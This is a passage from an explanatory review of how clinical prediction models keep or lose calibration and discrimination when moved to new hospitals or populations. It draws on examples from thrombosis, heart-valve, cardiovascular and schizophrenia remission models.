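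The same thing happened with a model for lung inflammation after radiotherapy. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* reports a c-statistic of 0.708 in the development data and 0.718 in another cohort where the condition was less common. But calibration-in-the-large in this cohort was −1.04, so only about 26% of patients with a predicted risk of 50% would be expected to develop the condition. The cohort had only 100 patients, and the confidence interval for its c-statistic was 0.576 to 0.831, so the evidence that discrimination held up is weaker than the evidence that the predicted risks were too high.

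The membership model needs individual data from the development study, which validators often cannot obtain, so Debray and colleagues ask developers to publish the mean and standard deviation of the linear predictor. If only summary tables are available, researchers can reconstruct approximate data, but this hides subtle differences. There is also no cut-off at which a validation stops testing reproducibility and starts testing transportability. A membership c-statistic can also be high because of a characteristic that has little effect on risk. In sample 2, for example, nobody used oral contraceptives, compared with 10% of the development patients, which helps to tell the samples apart even if it matters little for the predictions.

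### Sorting patients by similarity

A validation sample may contain some patients who closely resemble the development patients and others who do not, and a single membership c-statistic averages over them. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, instead measure each patient's similarity to the development patients. What the validator does with these measurements depends on where hospitals will use the model.

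If the development hospitals will use the model, the external patients serve only to test it. The validator weights them to resemble the development patients, the reverse of the weighting that Steingrimsson and colleagues use, and compares the model's performance with its performance in internal validation. The validator then checks how quickly performance worsens as patients become less similar to the development patients. If the external hospital will use the model, the validator measures performance in its whole population and then separates patients who resemble the development patients from those who do not.

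Azizmalayeri and colleagues measure similarity with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each patient's data into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original. They train it only on development patients, so it reconstructs similar patients well and unusual ones badly. They count a patient as dissimilar if the reconstruction error is larger than it is for 90% of development patients. Unlike a membership model, the autoencoder needs no retraining for each new dataset, and a developer can share it without sharing patient records. It can also capture curved relations between variables. In a simulation with two variables, logistic regression sometimes rated points far from the development data as more similar than nearer ones.

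They applied the framework to deaths within 30 days of a catheter procedure that replaces a heart valve. The data came from the five Dutch hospitals with the most patients, 10,693 in all. They left out each hospital in turn, built a model on the other four, and measured performance with the Brier score.

| Hospital left out | Deaths within 30 days | Gap between internal and external performance | Gap after weighting | Share of dissimilar patients |
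|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | Yes | Smaller or gone | Substantial |
| 2 | 3.2% | None reported | | Small |
| 3 | 3.8% | Yes | Smaller or gone | Small |
| 4 | 3.9% | Yes | Smaller or gone | Substantial |
| 5 | 2.7% | Yes | Still pronounced | Substantial |

In hospital 4, the error rose gradually as patients became less similar and then sharply in the least similar tenth. Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that the model built on the other four hospitals is suitable for use in those hospitals, provided software withholds predictions for very unusual patients. They would adapt the models before using them in hospitals 1, 4 and 5, where many patients are dissimilar. Doctors in hospital 5 inserted the valve through the groin artery in 56% of patients, compared with 80% to 95% elsewhere, which may partly explain why so many of its patients look unusual.

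Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that the gap remained in hospital 5 because, as in the first thrombosis sample, patients with the same characteristics had a different risk. After weighting, the death rate was still lower in hospital 5 (2.8%) than in the others (3.4%). But a lower death rate alone does not explain a worse Brier score, because the score usually improves when deaths are rarer.

The choice of measure also weakens the main finding, that the Brier score was markedly worse for dissimilar patients in every hospital. A group with a higher risk can have a worse Brier score even if every predicted risk is correct. The researchers also report the c-statistic for each group, which depends on how varied the patients in the group are. To show that the model fails for dissimilar patients, they would need to compare its calibration in the two groups.

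### Whether the cause matters to a doctor

Doctors might object that the cause of the drop is irrelevant to them. They have to decide about their own patients, and a model that cannot separate those at higher risk from those at lower risk is of little use for that.

For the decision to adopt a model, the objection is largely right. Suppose doctors in the two hospitals at the start of this section treat anyone with a risk of at least 30%. In the hospital where the risks are 20% and 80%, using the model means half of the patients avoid treatment, and the model's net benefit is 0.357, compared with 0.286 for treating everyone. In the hospital where the risks are 40% and 60%, everyone is above the threshold, so using the model leads to the same decisions as treating everyone. The model adds nothing there, even though all its risks are correct and the drop in performance comes from the different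 patients.

Swaminathan and colleagues argue that the cause of a drop in performance determines what the hospital should do next. If the coefficients are incorrect, updating the model can recover some of the loss. If the hospital's patients are more alike than those used to develop the model, re-estimating the coefficients will not help, and the hospital needs a new predictor that better distinguishes between its patients.

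The cause of a drop also matters when judging whether the model will work elsewhere. In Gulati and colleagues' validations of cardiovascular models, about half of the fall in the c-statistic came from the narrower range of patients in clinical trials, and a clinic that sees all kinds of patients should not expect that part of the fall. Overestimating a model because it was tested on unusually varied patients is more dangerous. Such a model can have a high c-statistic despite poor coefficients, as in HIT I, and then perform worse in a clinic with a more ordinary mix of patients.

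The benchmarks can fail to separate the two causes because they reflect only the characteristics that the model uses. Suppose that a model omits smoking, that smokers have a 30% risk and non-smokers a 10% risk, and that the patients are otherwise the same. If 20% of the development patients smoke, the model gives everyone a risk of 14%. In a hospital where half of the patients smoke, the average risk is 20%. The model-based concordance and the linear predictor would show no difference in case mix, so a validator would attribute the error to the model. A validator who had recorded smoking would attribute it to the patients. Debray and colleagues suspect an omission of this kind in the third thrombosis sample, whose patients were in secondary care. Their data allowed them to correct the risks for that setting but not to identify what the model had omitted.

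## Which performance measures should stay the same when a model moves?

Ploddi and colleagues' definitions require a model to maintain its predictive performance, but performance can hold steady on one measure and worsen on another. EuroSCORE's c-statistic stayed stable in Great Britain and Ireland while its predicted risks moved further and further from the actual risks. Researchers disagree about which measures should stay the same and whether it is a good sign when all of them do.

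Van Amsterdam (2025), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, argues that which performance measures should stay the same depends on whether the predictors cause the outcome or the outcome causes the predictors. Prognostic models often predict from causes, such as age and cholesterol for a future heart attack, while diagnostic models often predict from effects, such as chest pain and ECG changes for a current one. Van Amsterdam defines a shift in case mix as a change in the distribution of the cause, while the process that turns causes into effects stays the same. For a prognostic model, this is a change in the distribution of the predictors, P(X), known as covariate shift. For a diagnostic model, it is a change in the frequency of the disease, P(Y), known as prior probability shift.

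Calibration depends on P(Y | X), because it concerns how often patients with given predictor values have the outcome. Discrimination, as measured by sensitivity, specificity and the c-statistic, depends on P(X | Y), because it concerns the predicted risks of patients with the outcome and of patients without it. A shift in case mix leaves P(Y | X) unchanged when the predictors cause the outcome, and leaves P(X | Y) unchanged when the outcome causes the predictors. Van Amsterdam therefore expects prognostic models to keep their calibration and diagnostic models to keep their discrimination.

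Suppose a model uses a single yes-or-no characteristic. It predicts a risk of 50% for patients with the characteristic and 10% for those without it, and both figures are right in the original setting. In a new setting, the outcome is about half as common.

| | Original setting | New setting, if the characteristic is a cause | New setting, if it is an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the outcome | 30% | 14% | 14% |
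| Patients with the characteristic | 50% | 10% | 42% |
| Real risk when the model predicts 50% | 50% | 50% | 28% |
| Real risk when the model predicts 10% | 10% | 10% | 4% |
| Sensitivity | 83% | 36% | 83% |
| Specificity | 64% | 94% | 64% |
| c-statistic | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

If the characteristic is a cause, such as smoking, the outcome is rarer because fewer patients smoke. Each smoker's risk is still 50%, so the model stays perfectly calibrated, but most patients with the outcome are now non-smokers, and the model ranks them low. If the characteristic is an effect, such as a fever, the disease itself is rarer. Fever is as common as before among patients with the disease and among those without it, so sensitivity and specificity don't change. But a larger share of the patients with a fever have it for some other reason, so the predicted risk of 50% is far too high.

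### The two theorems

Under Van Amsterdam's first theorem, a model remains perfectly calibrated in a new setting if P(Y | X) is the same in both settings, every combination of predictor values in the new setting also occurs in the development setting, and the model's predicted risk is exactly right for each of those combinations. The calibration error is then zero for every kind of patient, so the average error stays at zero when the mix of patients changes.

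The third assumption is stronger than calibration in the usual sense, which requires only that, for example, 10% of the patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the outcome. A model that gives everyone the average risk is calibrated in this sense in its development population, but becomes miscalibrated if the share of high-risk patients changes. Van Amsterdam notes that if a model's errors depend on the predictors, its average calibration will generally change with the case mix. No real model is exactly right for every kind of patient, so we should expect prognostic models to keep their calibration only approximately.

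The second theorem concerns discrimination. If P(X | Y) is the same in both settings, and each setting has patients with and without the outcome, then sensitivity and specificity are the same in both settings at every threshold, and so is the c-statistic. This is because sensitivity depends only on patients with the outcome, specificity depends only on patients without it, and the distribution of predictors within each group is the same in both settings. The theorem doesn't require a good model, so even a badly overfitted diagnostic model would keep its c-statistic.

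Neither theorem applies when a third factor causes both the predictor and the outcome. Van Amsterdam's example is a model that predicts lung cancer from yellow fingers. Smoking causes both, so if smoking becomes less common, P(Y | X) and P(X | Y) can both change, and no performance measure is guaranteed to stay the same.

### Evidence from models in use

Van Amsterdam illustrated the theorems with simulated patients in screening, general practice and hospital. The simulation followed the theorems' assumptions, so its results necessarily matched the theory. A more informative test used the registry of cardiovascular models that Wessler and colleagues had reviewed. For 1,170 validations of 342 models, the registry had a c-statistic from both the original study and the validation. Van Amsterdam calculated the change in each c-statistic as a share of the original distance from 0.5. If the theory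 is right, this change should be due to chance alone in diagnostic models that predict purely from effects, and should vary more in prognostic models.

The variance of the change in c-statistic was about 8.2 times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1), so the c-statistics of prognostic models typically moved almost three times as far. But only 11 of the 342 models were diagnostic, and they had only 16 validations. The interval is probably also too narrow, because many validations are of the same model and so are not independent. The diagnostic models may also have been validated in populations more like their development populations, which would produce the same result. Van Amsterdam concedes that treating every diagnostic model as predicting from effects may be too crude. The registry had no usable figures on calibration, so the study could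 not test that half of the theory.

*Performance of the Framingham risk models and pooled cohort equations* covers well-known models that predict ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease from factors such as age and cholesterol. The average ratio of observed to expected events ranged from 0.58 to 0.79, depending on the model and patients' sex, and it varied considerably between populations. This counts against the expectation that calibration is stable in prognostic models, like these, that predict largely from causes. The c-statistics fit the theory a little better. Among women they were highest in studies with a varied case mix, though there was no such trend among men.

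Other prognostic models show the same pattern. Van Calster and colleagues (2023) describe models that predict kidney injury in hospital, developed on patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested on admissions up to 2012. The c-statistics stayed near 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated risk. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of a Polish intensive-care registry from 2010 to 2020, reports that discrimination was stable and calibration slopes stayed near 1 in later patients, but the calibration intercept changed and the model predicted too many deaths. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that calibration is typically more vulnerable than discrimination to differences between places and periods.

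These results are consistent with the first theorem, because its assumptions probably did not hold. The data for the cardiovascular models came partly from the 1970s, before doctors prescribed statins, and better treatment lowers the risk of patients who have the same risk factors. Some validations also defined the outcome differently. Both differences change P(Y | X). But the results do call into question how often case mix shifts alone. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, consider it more common than not in healthcare for several components to change at once.

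The discrimination of diagnostic models can also change when they move. Van Calster and colleagues report that several models for ovarian cancer had c-statistics between 0.90 and 0.95 in specialist cancer centres and between 0.85 and 0.93 elsewhere. The thrombosis model of Debray and colleagues had a c-statistic of 0.76 in one validation sample and 0.85 in another.

### Causes and effects in simulated patients

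In *Assessing the transportability of clinical prediction models for cognitive impairment*, Fehr, Piccininni and colleagues (2023) compared predictors of both kinds for a single outcome. They used data from 1,737 participants in an American and Canadian study of Alzheimer's disease, 70% of whom had cognitive impairment. They drew a causal diagram from the medical literature, adjusted it to fit the data, estimated the strength of each arrow and used the result to simulate patients.

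One set of models predicted impairment from its direct causes in the diagram, including age, education, two proteins in the spinal fluid and APOE ε4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Another set used only effects of impairment, such as brain volumes and scores on a memory and thinking test. A third used all the variables. Fehr and colleagues tested the models on new artificial populations. In one, the average age was 35 instead of about 73. The table compares how logistic regression models performed in that population and in the original one.

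| Predictors | Increase in average calibration error | Change in c-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Causes of impairment | 0.009 | +0.01 |
| Effects of impairment | 0.300 | −0.02 |
| All variables | 0.031 | Close to 0 |

When the predictors were effects of the outcome, the gap between predicted and observed risk grew by 30 percentage points on average, because test scores improved much more than impairment declined. The average score rose from 27.3 to 29.6 out of 30, but the share of people with impairment fell only from 70.0% to 68.3%, so a good score no longer indicated the same risk.

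The ranking was the same in the other populations, but the gaps were sometimes small. When Fehr and colleagues reduced the share of people with APOE ε4 from 47% to 5%, the difference between the models based on causes and those based on effects was only 0.008. The c-statistics followed no consistent pattern. In two of the populations, the c-statistic of the models based on effects rose by 0.03. Fehr and colleagues conclude that a test of transportability has to include calibration.

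The simulation favours models based on causes, because the artificial outcome was generated from those causes in the same way in every population. It also gave cognitive impairment to about 68% of the simulated 35-year-olds, which is implausible. This happened because the original participants were all 55 or older and the estimated effect of age on impairment was slightly negative. The pattern was also less clear for random forests and boosted trees, two machine-learning methods that were poorly calibrated even in the original population. This is consistent with the first theorem, which applies only to models that are well calibrated in the original population.

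### When neither measure changes

Van Amsterdam argues that a real shift in case mix should change either a model's discrimination or its calibration, so if neither changes in a new setting, the settings were not meaningfully different and the validation was an easy test. Most researchers would instead say that such a model has transported well. There is stronger evidence that a diagnostic model is robust when its c-statistic stays the same while its calibration changes, because the change in calibration shows that the settings differ, and discrimination is the measure that should stay the same for a diagnostic model.

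The bowel cancer models of Bertsimas and colleagues support this warning. The Johns Hopkins model was well calibrated in two cities with a similar risk of recurrence, but this was a poor guide to its calibration in Graz, where the risk was much lower.

But van Amsterdam's inference is not strictly valid. As van Amsterdam acknowledges in a footnote, two changes in the distribution of risk can cancel out and leave a prognostic model's c-statistic unchanged. This happens in the smoking example if 27% of patients smoke instead of 50% and each patient's predicted risk is still correct. The outcome frequency falls from 30% to 21%, but the c-statistic is 0.74 in both settings, because sensitivity falls from 83% to 65% while specificity rises from 64% to 83%. A validator who looked only at calibration and the c-statistic would see no change and might wrongly conclude that the patients were alike.

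Similarly, in simulations by Fehr and colleagues, the models based on causes kept almost the same calibration and c-statistic in a population nearly 40 years younger. Van Amsterdam could reply that the shift was not meaningful, since age had little effect on how many people were impaired. That reply is reasonable, but then "different" has to refer to patients' risks, not their characteristics.

Stability in one measure can mislead too. EuroSCORE kept its c-statistic while its calibration worsened, a pattern van Amsterdam associates with a robust diagnostic model. But EuroSCORE is prognostic, and its calibration probably worsened because heart surgery became safer. In small validation studies, measures can also appear to change, or to stay the same, by chance. Comparing the patients directly, for example through the mean and spread of the linear predictor, is therefore a better way to judge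 how hard a test was than inferring this from the results. A hospital that has validated a model on its own patients can be satisfied if discrimination and calibration are both good, whatever this implies about other hospitals.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the spectrum effect

Many doctors learn that sensitivity and specificity are properties of a test and don't depend on how common the disease is. By the second theorem, this holds when patients with the disease look the same everywhere, and so do patients without it. Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, examined this in 6,909 studies of diagnostic tests from 552 meta-analyses. Within each meta-analysis, they compared the quarter of studies in which the disease was most common with the quarter in which it was rarest. Where the disease was most common, the odds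 that a test detected a patient with the disease were 1.47 times as high, and the odds that it correctly cleared a patient without the disease were 0.47 times as high.

If a test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% where the disease is rarest, these ratios imply a sensitivity of about 85% and a specificity of about 81% where it is most common. The c-statistic of a test with a yes-or-no result is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, so it falls only from 0.85 to 0.83. A diagnostic model's c-statistic can therefore change little even when its error rates at a given threshold change, which may partly explain why the c-statistics of diagnostic models moved so little in van Amsterdam's reanalysis.

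Murad and colleagues also describe a smaller analysis of 23 meta-analyses. It also found lower specificity where disease was more common, but no consistent pattern for sensitivity. Some changes reached 40 percentage points.

The main explanation is the **spectrum effect**, the tendency of a test to perform differently in patients with more or less severe disease. Many diseases are a matter of degree, and doctors diagnose them using a cut-off, such as a blood glucose level for diabetes. Where the disease is common, more of the patients who have it are well above the cut-off and easy to detect, while more of those without it are just below the cut-off and likely to get a false positive result. Butler and colleagues describe how a policy can cause the effect. If a country extends lung cancer screening to more people, doctors find more cancers early, before patients lose weight, so weight loss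 becomes a less sensitive sign of lung cancer, although the disease itself has not changed.

Performance can also vary enough between patients to affect decisions. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a study of an exercise test for coronary artery disease. The positive likelihood ratio, the factor by which a positive result multiplies the odds of disease, was 17.0 in people with a systolic blood pressure of 100–140 and 3.8 in those with higher pressure. A positive result would raise a 20% risk of disease to 81% in the first group and 49% in the second.

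The association that Murad and colleagues found may come partly from how researchers ran the studies. For instance, if the reference test that decides who has the disease is imperfect, it distorts the measured accuracy by an amount that depends on prevalence. Whatever the cause, doctors should be wary of accuracy figures from a study in which the disease was much more or less common than it is among their own patients.

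### Three ways to carry over one marker

Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen (2025), in *Transportability of Prognostic Markers*, go further and argue that no measure of performance is intrinsic to a marker, by which they mean any test, biomarker or prediction model. They start from the causes of a disease. In their example the disease is Alzheimer's and the marker, T, is the APOE ε4 variant. Some carriers never develop the disease, so it must also require other causes, which they call U. Some non-carriers do develop it, so there must be alternative causes, V, that can take the variant's place. A person develops the disease if:

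(T or V) and U

If the variant, U and V are independent, a carrier's risk is the frequency of U, and a non-carrier's risk is the frequency of U multiplied by the frequency of V. In the source population, 25% of people carry the variant, 30% have U and 15% have V, so the risk is 30% for carriers and 4.5% for non-carriers, and 10.9% of people develop the disease. In the target population, 30% carry the variant, 40% have U and 20% have V, so the true risk is 40% for carriers and 8% for non-carriers, and 17.6% of people develop the disease.

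Suppose that researchers know the results from the source population but only the overall frequency of the disease, 17.6%, in the target population. They have three ways to estimate the risks there:

| | Carrier's risk (positive predictive value) | Non-carrier's risk | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source population | 0.300 | 0.045 | 0.690 | 0.804 |
| Target population, true values | 0.400 | 0.080 | 0.682 | 0.782 |
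| Carry over the predictive values | 0.300 | 0.045 | 0.741 | 0.761 |
| Carry over sensitivity and specificity | 0.429 | 0.076 | 0.690 | 0.804 |
| Proportional-odds method | 0.382 | 0.077 | 0.703 | 0.757 |

Carrying over the predictive values means using the published risks unchanged, which ignores what the researchers know about the target population. This is correct only if a higher share of carriers fully explains why the disease is more common there. For that to bring the disease frequency to 17.6%, 51% of people would have to carry the variant.

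Carrying over sensitivity and specificity uses Bayes' rule:

odds of disease in carriers = odds of disease in the population × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

For the target population, this gives odds of 0.214 × 0.690 / 0.196 = 0.75, or a risk of 42.9%. Multiplying the odds of the original 30% risk by 1.75, the ratio of the disease odds in the two populations, gives the same answer. So researchers who adjust a model's predictions using only the new outcome frequency, as in the flu example, are applying Bayes' rule and assuming that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Sadatsafavi and colleagues found no simple and plausible way for the three causes to vary that would keep both measures constant for a prognostic marker.

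Their own proposal, the proportional-odds method, treats all the causes as equally responsible for the difference. It multiplies the odds of T, U and V by a common factor, chosen to give the correct overall frequency of the disease. Here the factor is 1.44, which raises the frequency of U from 30% to 38.2%, the new estimate of a carrier's risk.

The proportional-odds estimate is the closest to the true 40%, but the example favours the method because all three causes are more common in the target population. The method also does worse than Bayes' rule on sensitivity and specificity. Sadatsafavi and colleagues measure a method's overall error as the information lost when its two-by-two table of marker and disease replaces the true one. In this example, the loss is 0.0018 bits for Bayes' rule, slightly more for the proportional-odds method (0.0023), and much more for keeping the old predictive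 values (0.022).

They also simulated 10,000 pairs of populations for each of several patterns of variation, and no method was best for every pattern. Keeping the predictive values lost no information when only the marker's frequency varied, while Bayes' rule always lost some. When the causes tended to rise and fall together, which Sadatsafavi and colleagues think is common, Bayes' rule did better than keeping the predictive values. The proportional-odds method did best, which is unsurprising because the simulated populations nearly met its assumption.

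Knowledge of the disease can narrow the choice among the three methods. Poverty and poor access to care may raise the frequency of high blood pressure and other causes of heart disease together, which fits the proportional-odds method. A rare inherited mutation that raises the risk of bowel cancer may be equally common everywhere, in which case differences in bowel cancer rates between populations must come from other causes. None of the methods fits that case, because each attributes at least part of the difference to the marker's frequency.

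### How far the two arguments conflict

Van Amsterdam agrees with Sadatsafavi and colleagues on the mathematics. If only the marker's frequency varies, the predictive values are constant, which is the first theorem applied to a single marker. Sadatsafavi and colleagues also sketch a diagnostic version, in which a test is positive if (disease or V) and U. By the second theorem, its sensitivity and specificity are constant if U and V are. For troponin, V would include kidney disease, which can also raise the level, so a hospital with many kidney patients would see more false positives.

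Van Amsterdam thinks it reasonable to assume, as a first description, that settings differ only in the measured causes, but warns that a model may be miscalibrated if causes outside it also vary. Sadatsafavi and colleagues doubt that only the causes researchers happen to measure will vary. Even QRISK3, a British model for cardiovascular disease with up to 22 predictors, leaves out environmental exposures and the quality of preventive care. The poor calibration of the cardiovascular models in many populations supports this doubt.

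The disagreement affects how a hospital should update a model. In the fever example, Bayes' rule turns the predicted 50% into the correct 28%. In the smoking example, the true risk is still 50%, so the same adjustment would make a correct model wrong. As in the earlier T-MACS example, a hospital can tell the two situations apart by checking whether the model already predicts the right number of cases.

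*ARMD-Predict*, the model for antibiotic resistance, provides a small test of the adjustment. Its developers left out one site at a time and adjusted the predictions to that site's resistance rate. The average calibration error fell from 0.044 to 0.033, and calibration improved in 15 of 20 combinations of site and model. In the five combinations where the resistance rate differed from the training data by at least 3 percentage points, the average error fell from 0.061 to 0.037, and calibration improved in four.

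### Models that mix causes and effects

Many models use both kinds of predictor. A diagnostic model may combine symptoms, which the disease causes, with age, which contributes to the disease. Neither theorem covers such a model, so its developer has no guarantee that either measure will stay the same. Van Amsterdam suggests that developers who want dependable performance should, where possible, use only causes or only effects, depending on the model's purpose. Effects are the better choice in an emergency department that has to decide whom to see first, because discrimination matters most there. In the prevention of heart disease, doctors treat patients above a certain risk, so calibration matters most and causes are preferable. Van Amsterdam adds that a model containing effects will probably need recalibration in every new setting if its calibration matters, while a change in the c-statistic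 of a model based on causes may not be a reason to refit it.

Modellers have limited freedom to choose between causes and effects of the outcome as predictors. Prognostic models cannot use effects because the outcome has not happened yet, but many of their predictors are signs of a hidden disease process that also leads to the outcome. Like yellow fingers, these predictors do not ensure that either measure stays the same when the model moves. In diagnosis, effects are often the most informative predictors, and T-MACS would be of little use without troponin and the ECG.

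Separating the two kinds can also reduce accuracy. In the simulations of Fehr and colleagues, models that used all the variables had higher c-statistics in every population than models that used only causes. Their calibration worsened only slightly more, by 0.031 compared with 0.009 in the youngest population. Fehr and colleagues suggest studying whether recalibration could remove that difference without reducing discrimination. Recalibrating with a new intercept and a positive slope leaves the ranking of patients unchanged, so a hospital with enough local outcomes to estimate them has little reason to give up informative predictors. A hospital without such data has more reason to use a model based on causes, if risks for similar patients are about the same there as in the development population.

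## Models that predict response to treatment

A doctor needs more than a risk estimate to choose a treatment. Some models meant to help with that choice predict a patient's outcome on a treatment. Others predict the treatment's benefit, meaning the difference it will make to that patient compared with an alternative. Researchers call both kinds of prediction personalised.

Suppose patient A has a 70% chance of remission on a drug and a 65% chance without it, while patient B has a 40% chance on the drug and a 10% chance without it. A model that predicts outcomes on the drug ranks A above B, but the drug raises A's chance by only 5 percentage points and B's by 30. A doctor who prescribed the drug only to patients likely to reach remission on it would therefore treat A and not B, even though B would benefit more.

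Researchers can check a predicted outcome by waiting to see what happens. They cannot check one person's predicted benefit in this way, because the patient either takes the drug or does not, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Hoogland, Efthimiou and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions*, therefore define benefit through potential outcomes, the outcomes a patient would have under each treatment. For a bad outcome such as death, this gives:

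benefit for patients with characteristics x = risk without treatment, given x − risk with treatment, given x

A randomised trial lets researchers estimate both risks. Patients are assigned to treatment at random, so treated and untreated patients with the same characteristics are comparable.

A model can predict outcomes well but treatment benefit poorly. Efthimiou, Hoogland and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice*, showed this with a simulated trial of 1,000 patients, in which they knew each patient's true benefit. Model 1 left out some predictors of the outcome but included both characteristics that changed the treatment's effect. Model 2 used more predictors but did not let the treatment's effect vary with one of those two characteristics.

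| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the predicted outcome | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Share of the variation in outcomes explained | 26% | 33% |
| Typical error in the predicted benefit | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Share of the variation in benefit explained | 95% | 32% |

A developer who compared the models on outcomes would choose model 2, whose errors in predicting benefit are more than three times as large.

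### Outcome prediction in five antipsychotic trials

Even predicting the outcome can be difficult outside the original study. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) used five international trials that randomly assigned people with schizophrenia to an antipsychotic or a placebo. One trial enrolled teenagers, one older adults, one adults in a first episode, and two adults with chronic illness. The researchers predicted remission after four weeks in 1,513 patients from 217 predictors, including symptom scores, psychiatric history, blood tests and the assigned treatment. They mainly used the elastic net, a form of regression that shrinks coefficients and drops weak predictors.

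They measured performance by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for which 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Test | Average balanced accuracy | Range | Results above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the patients used to build the model | 0.72 | 0.66 to 0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Cross-validation within one trial | 0.60 | 0.56 to 0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Built in one trial, tested in another | 0.54 | 0.48 to 0.61 | 3 of 20 |
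| Built on four trials, tested on the fifth | 0.54 | 0.50 to 0.58 | 2 of 5 |

Pooling four trials, a form of internal-external cross-validation, did no better than using one. Chekroud and colleagues suggest that patients with the same diagnosis may differ too much between trials, or that the trials may not have recorded important factors, such as patients' social circumstances. They also suggest that outcomes may depend on details of recruitment and treatment that are the same for everyone in a trial, so a model built in that trial cannot estimate their effect.

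Two thirds of the fall from 0.72 to 0.54 in the table had already occurred in cross-validation, where the new patients came from the same trial, so that part is ordinary optimism. Only the remaining fall, from 0.60 to 0.54, might reflect differences between trials.

Balanced accuracy also depends on the threshold for predicting remission. Suppose half of the patients have a 10% chance of remission, the other half have a 40% chance, and a model predicts both probabilities correctly. Its c-statistic is 0.70. At a threshold of 50% it predicts no remissions, which gives a sensitivity of 0, a specificity of 1 and a balanced accuracy of 0.5. At a threshold of 30%, its balanced accuracy is 0.70. Remission rates in four of the five trials were between 24% and 32%, so the choice of threshold could matter.

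### Held-out patients and held-out trials

Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, argue that the poor results could be due to using too many predictors. When a dataset is small, adding predictors improves a model at first and then makes it worse through overfitting. Statisticians call this the peaking phenomenon.

Hieronymus and colleagues obtained data on 4,634 patients from 18 placebo-controlled trials, including the five in the earlier study. They kept 33 predictors: 30 symptom ratings, age, sex and whether the patient received an antipsychotic. They then added simulated noise predictors to match the numbers of predictors in the earlier study. With 1,032 to 1,414 training patients, the noise lowered the average balanced accuracy of the elastic net from 0.58 to 0.54, and that of random forests, which combine many decision trees,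 from 0.61 to 0.53.

In this comparison, the "unseen" patients came from the same pool of 18 trials as the training patients. The result therefore shows that a model can fail with no difference between trials at all, but it does not test whether a model carries over to a new trial. Hieronymus and colleagues tested that separately, on three trials without a placebo group that they had used neither for training nor for tuning. For these tests they combined five types of model, all using the 33 predictors:

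| Training patients | Tested on | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 384 | Other patients from the 18 trials | 0.60 |
| 4,384 | Other patients from the 18 trials | 0.63 |
| 384 | 1,508 patients in three other trials | 0.63 |
| 4,384 | 1,508 patients in three other trials | 0.68 |

The models generalised to held-out trials, even when trained on only 384 patients. Hieronymus and colleagues also left out each of the 18 trials in turn, and in 16 of them accuracy was within the range expected for the same number of randomly chosen patients. This result is weaker evidence of generalisation because many of the trials were small, the expected ranges were wide, and the researchers had tuned the models on all 18 trials.

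The two studies still ran different tests. The 384 patients were a random sample from 18 trials, so they were probably more varied than the patients in any one trial. Chekroud and colleagues trained their models on either one trial or four. The three held-out trials tested the same two related drugs as the training trials, risperidone and paliperidone.

The reply also does not prove that surplus predictors caused the earlier failure, because all five of the earlier elastic net results fell within both the range that Hieronymus and colleagues found with added noise and the range they found without it. They acknowledge that differences between trials may have contributed, but conclude that these differences are not an insurmountable barrier. They also describe a balanced accuracy of 0.63 to 0.68 as far from clinically useful, and could not tell how much of it came from the trivial fact that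 patients whose symptoms are already close to the remission cut-off are more likely to cross it.

### Where patients end up and how much they change

That last doubt also applies to the most encouraging result so far. In *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025) built models in two very different cohorts and tested each in the other. One had 594 people with established schizophrenia, of whom 30.5% were in remission after three months. The other had 323 people in a first episode of psychosis, of whom 67.8% were in remission.

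| | Model from established patients | Model from first-episode patients |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy in its own cohort | 69.0% | 62.4% |
| Balanced accuracy in the other cohort | 63.5% | 65.7% |
| Average calibration error in its own cohort | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Average calibration error in the other cohort | 0.23 | 0.18 |

Balanced accuracy remained reasonably good, but the predicted risks were inaccurate. The model from established patients overestimated the risk of not recovering in the first-episode cohort, as expected, since remission is more than twice as common there.

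The result also depended on the outcome, as the models predicted how ill patients would be much better than how much they would improve. In the other cohort, the correlations between predicted and actual values were 0.40 and 0.58 for the total symptom score at three months, but only 0.20 and 0.14 for the percentage change in symptoms since the start of treatment. Models that predicted whether symptoms would fall by at least 25% failed in the other cohort.

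Coutts and colleagues checked whether the models relied only on how ill patients were at the start. They divided patients into four groups by initial severity and found that the remission model from established patients did best in the two middle groups, with a balanced accuracy of 60% to 62%. They take this as evidence that the model uses other information too. But accuracy in all four groups was below the overall 69%, which suggests that initial severity accounts for part of the model's accuracy.

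A prediction that a patient will do poorly on one drug does not show that another would work better. Coutts and colleagues suggest that doctors might start clozapine earlier in patients whom a model identifies as unlikely to respond to other antipsychotics. Nobody in the two cohorts was taking clozapine, so the models contain no information about which of these patients it would help.

Burghoorn, Booij and colleagues (2024), in *Externally validated clinical prediction models for estimating treatment outcomes*, reviewed such models for mood, anxiety and psychotic disorders. They searched the literature up to November 2021 and combined results for 28 models from 21 studies. The average discrimination was 0.72, with a prediction interval from 0.46 to 0.89, so discrimination in a new study could range from slightly worse than chance to very good. When they left out studies that reported only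 accuracy at a single threshold, the average was 0.76 and the interval was 0.51 to 0.90.

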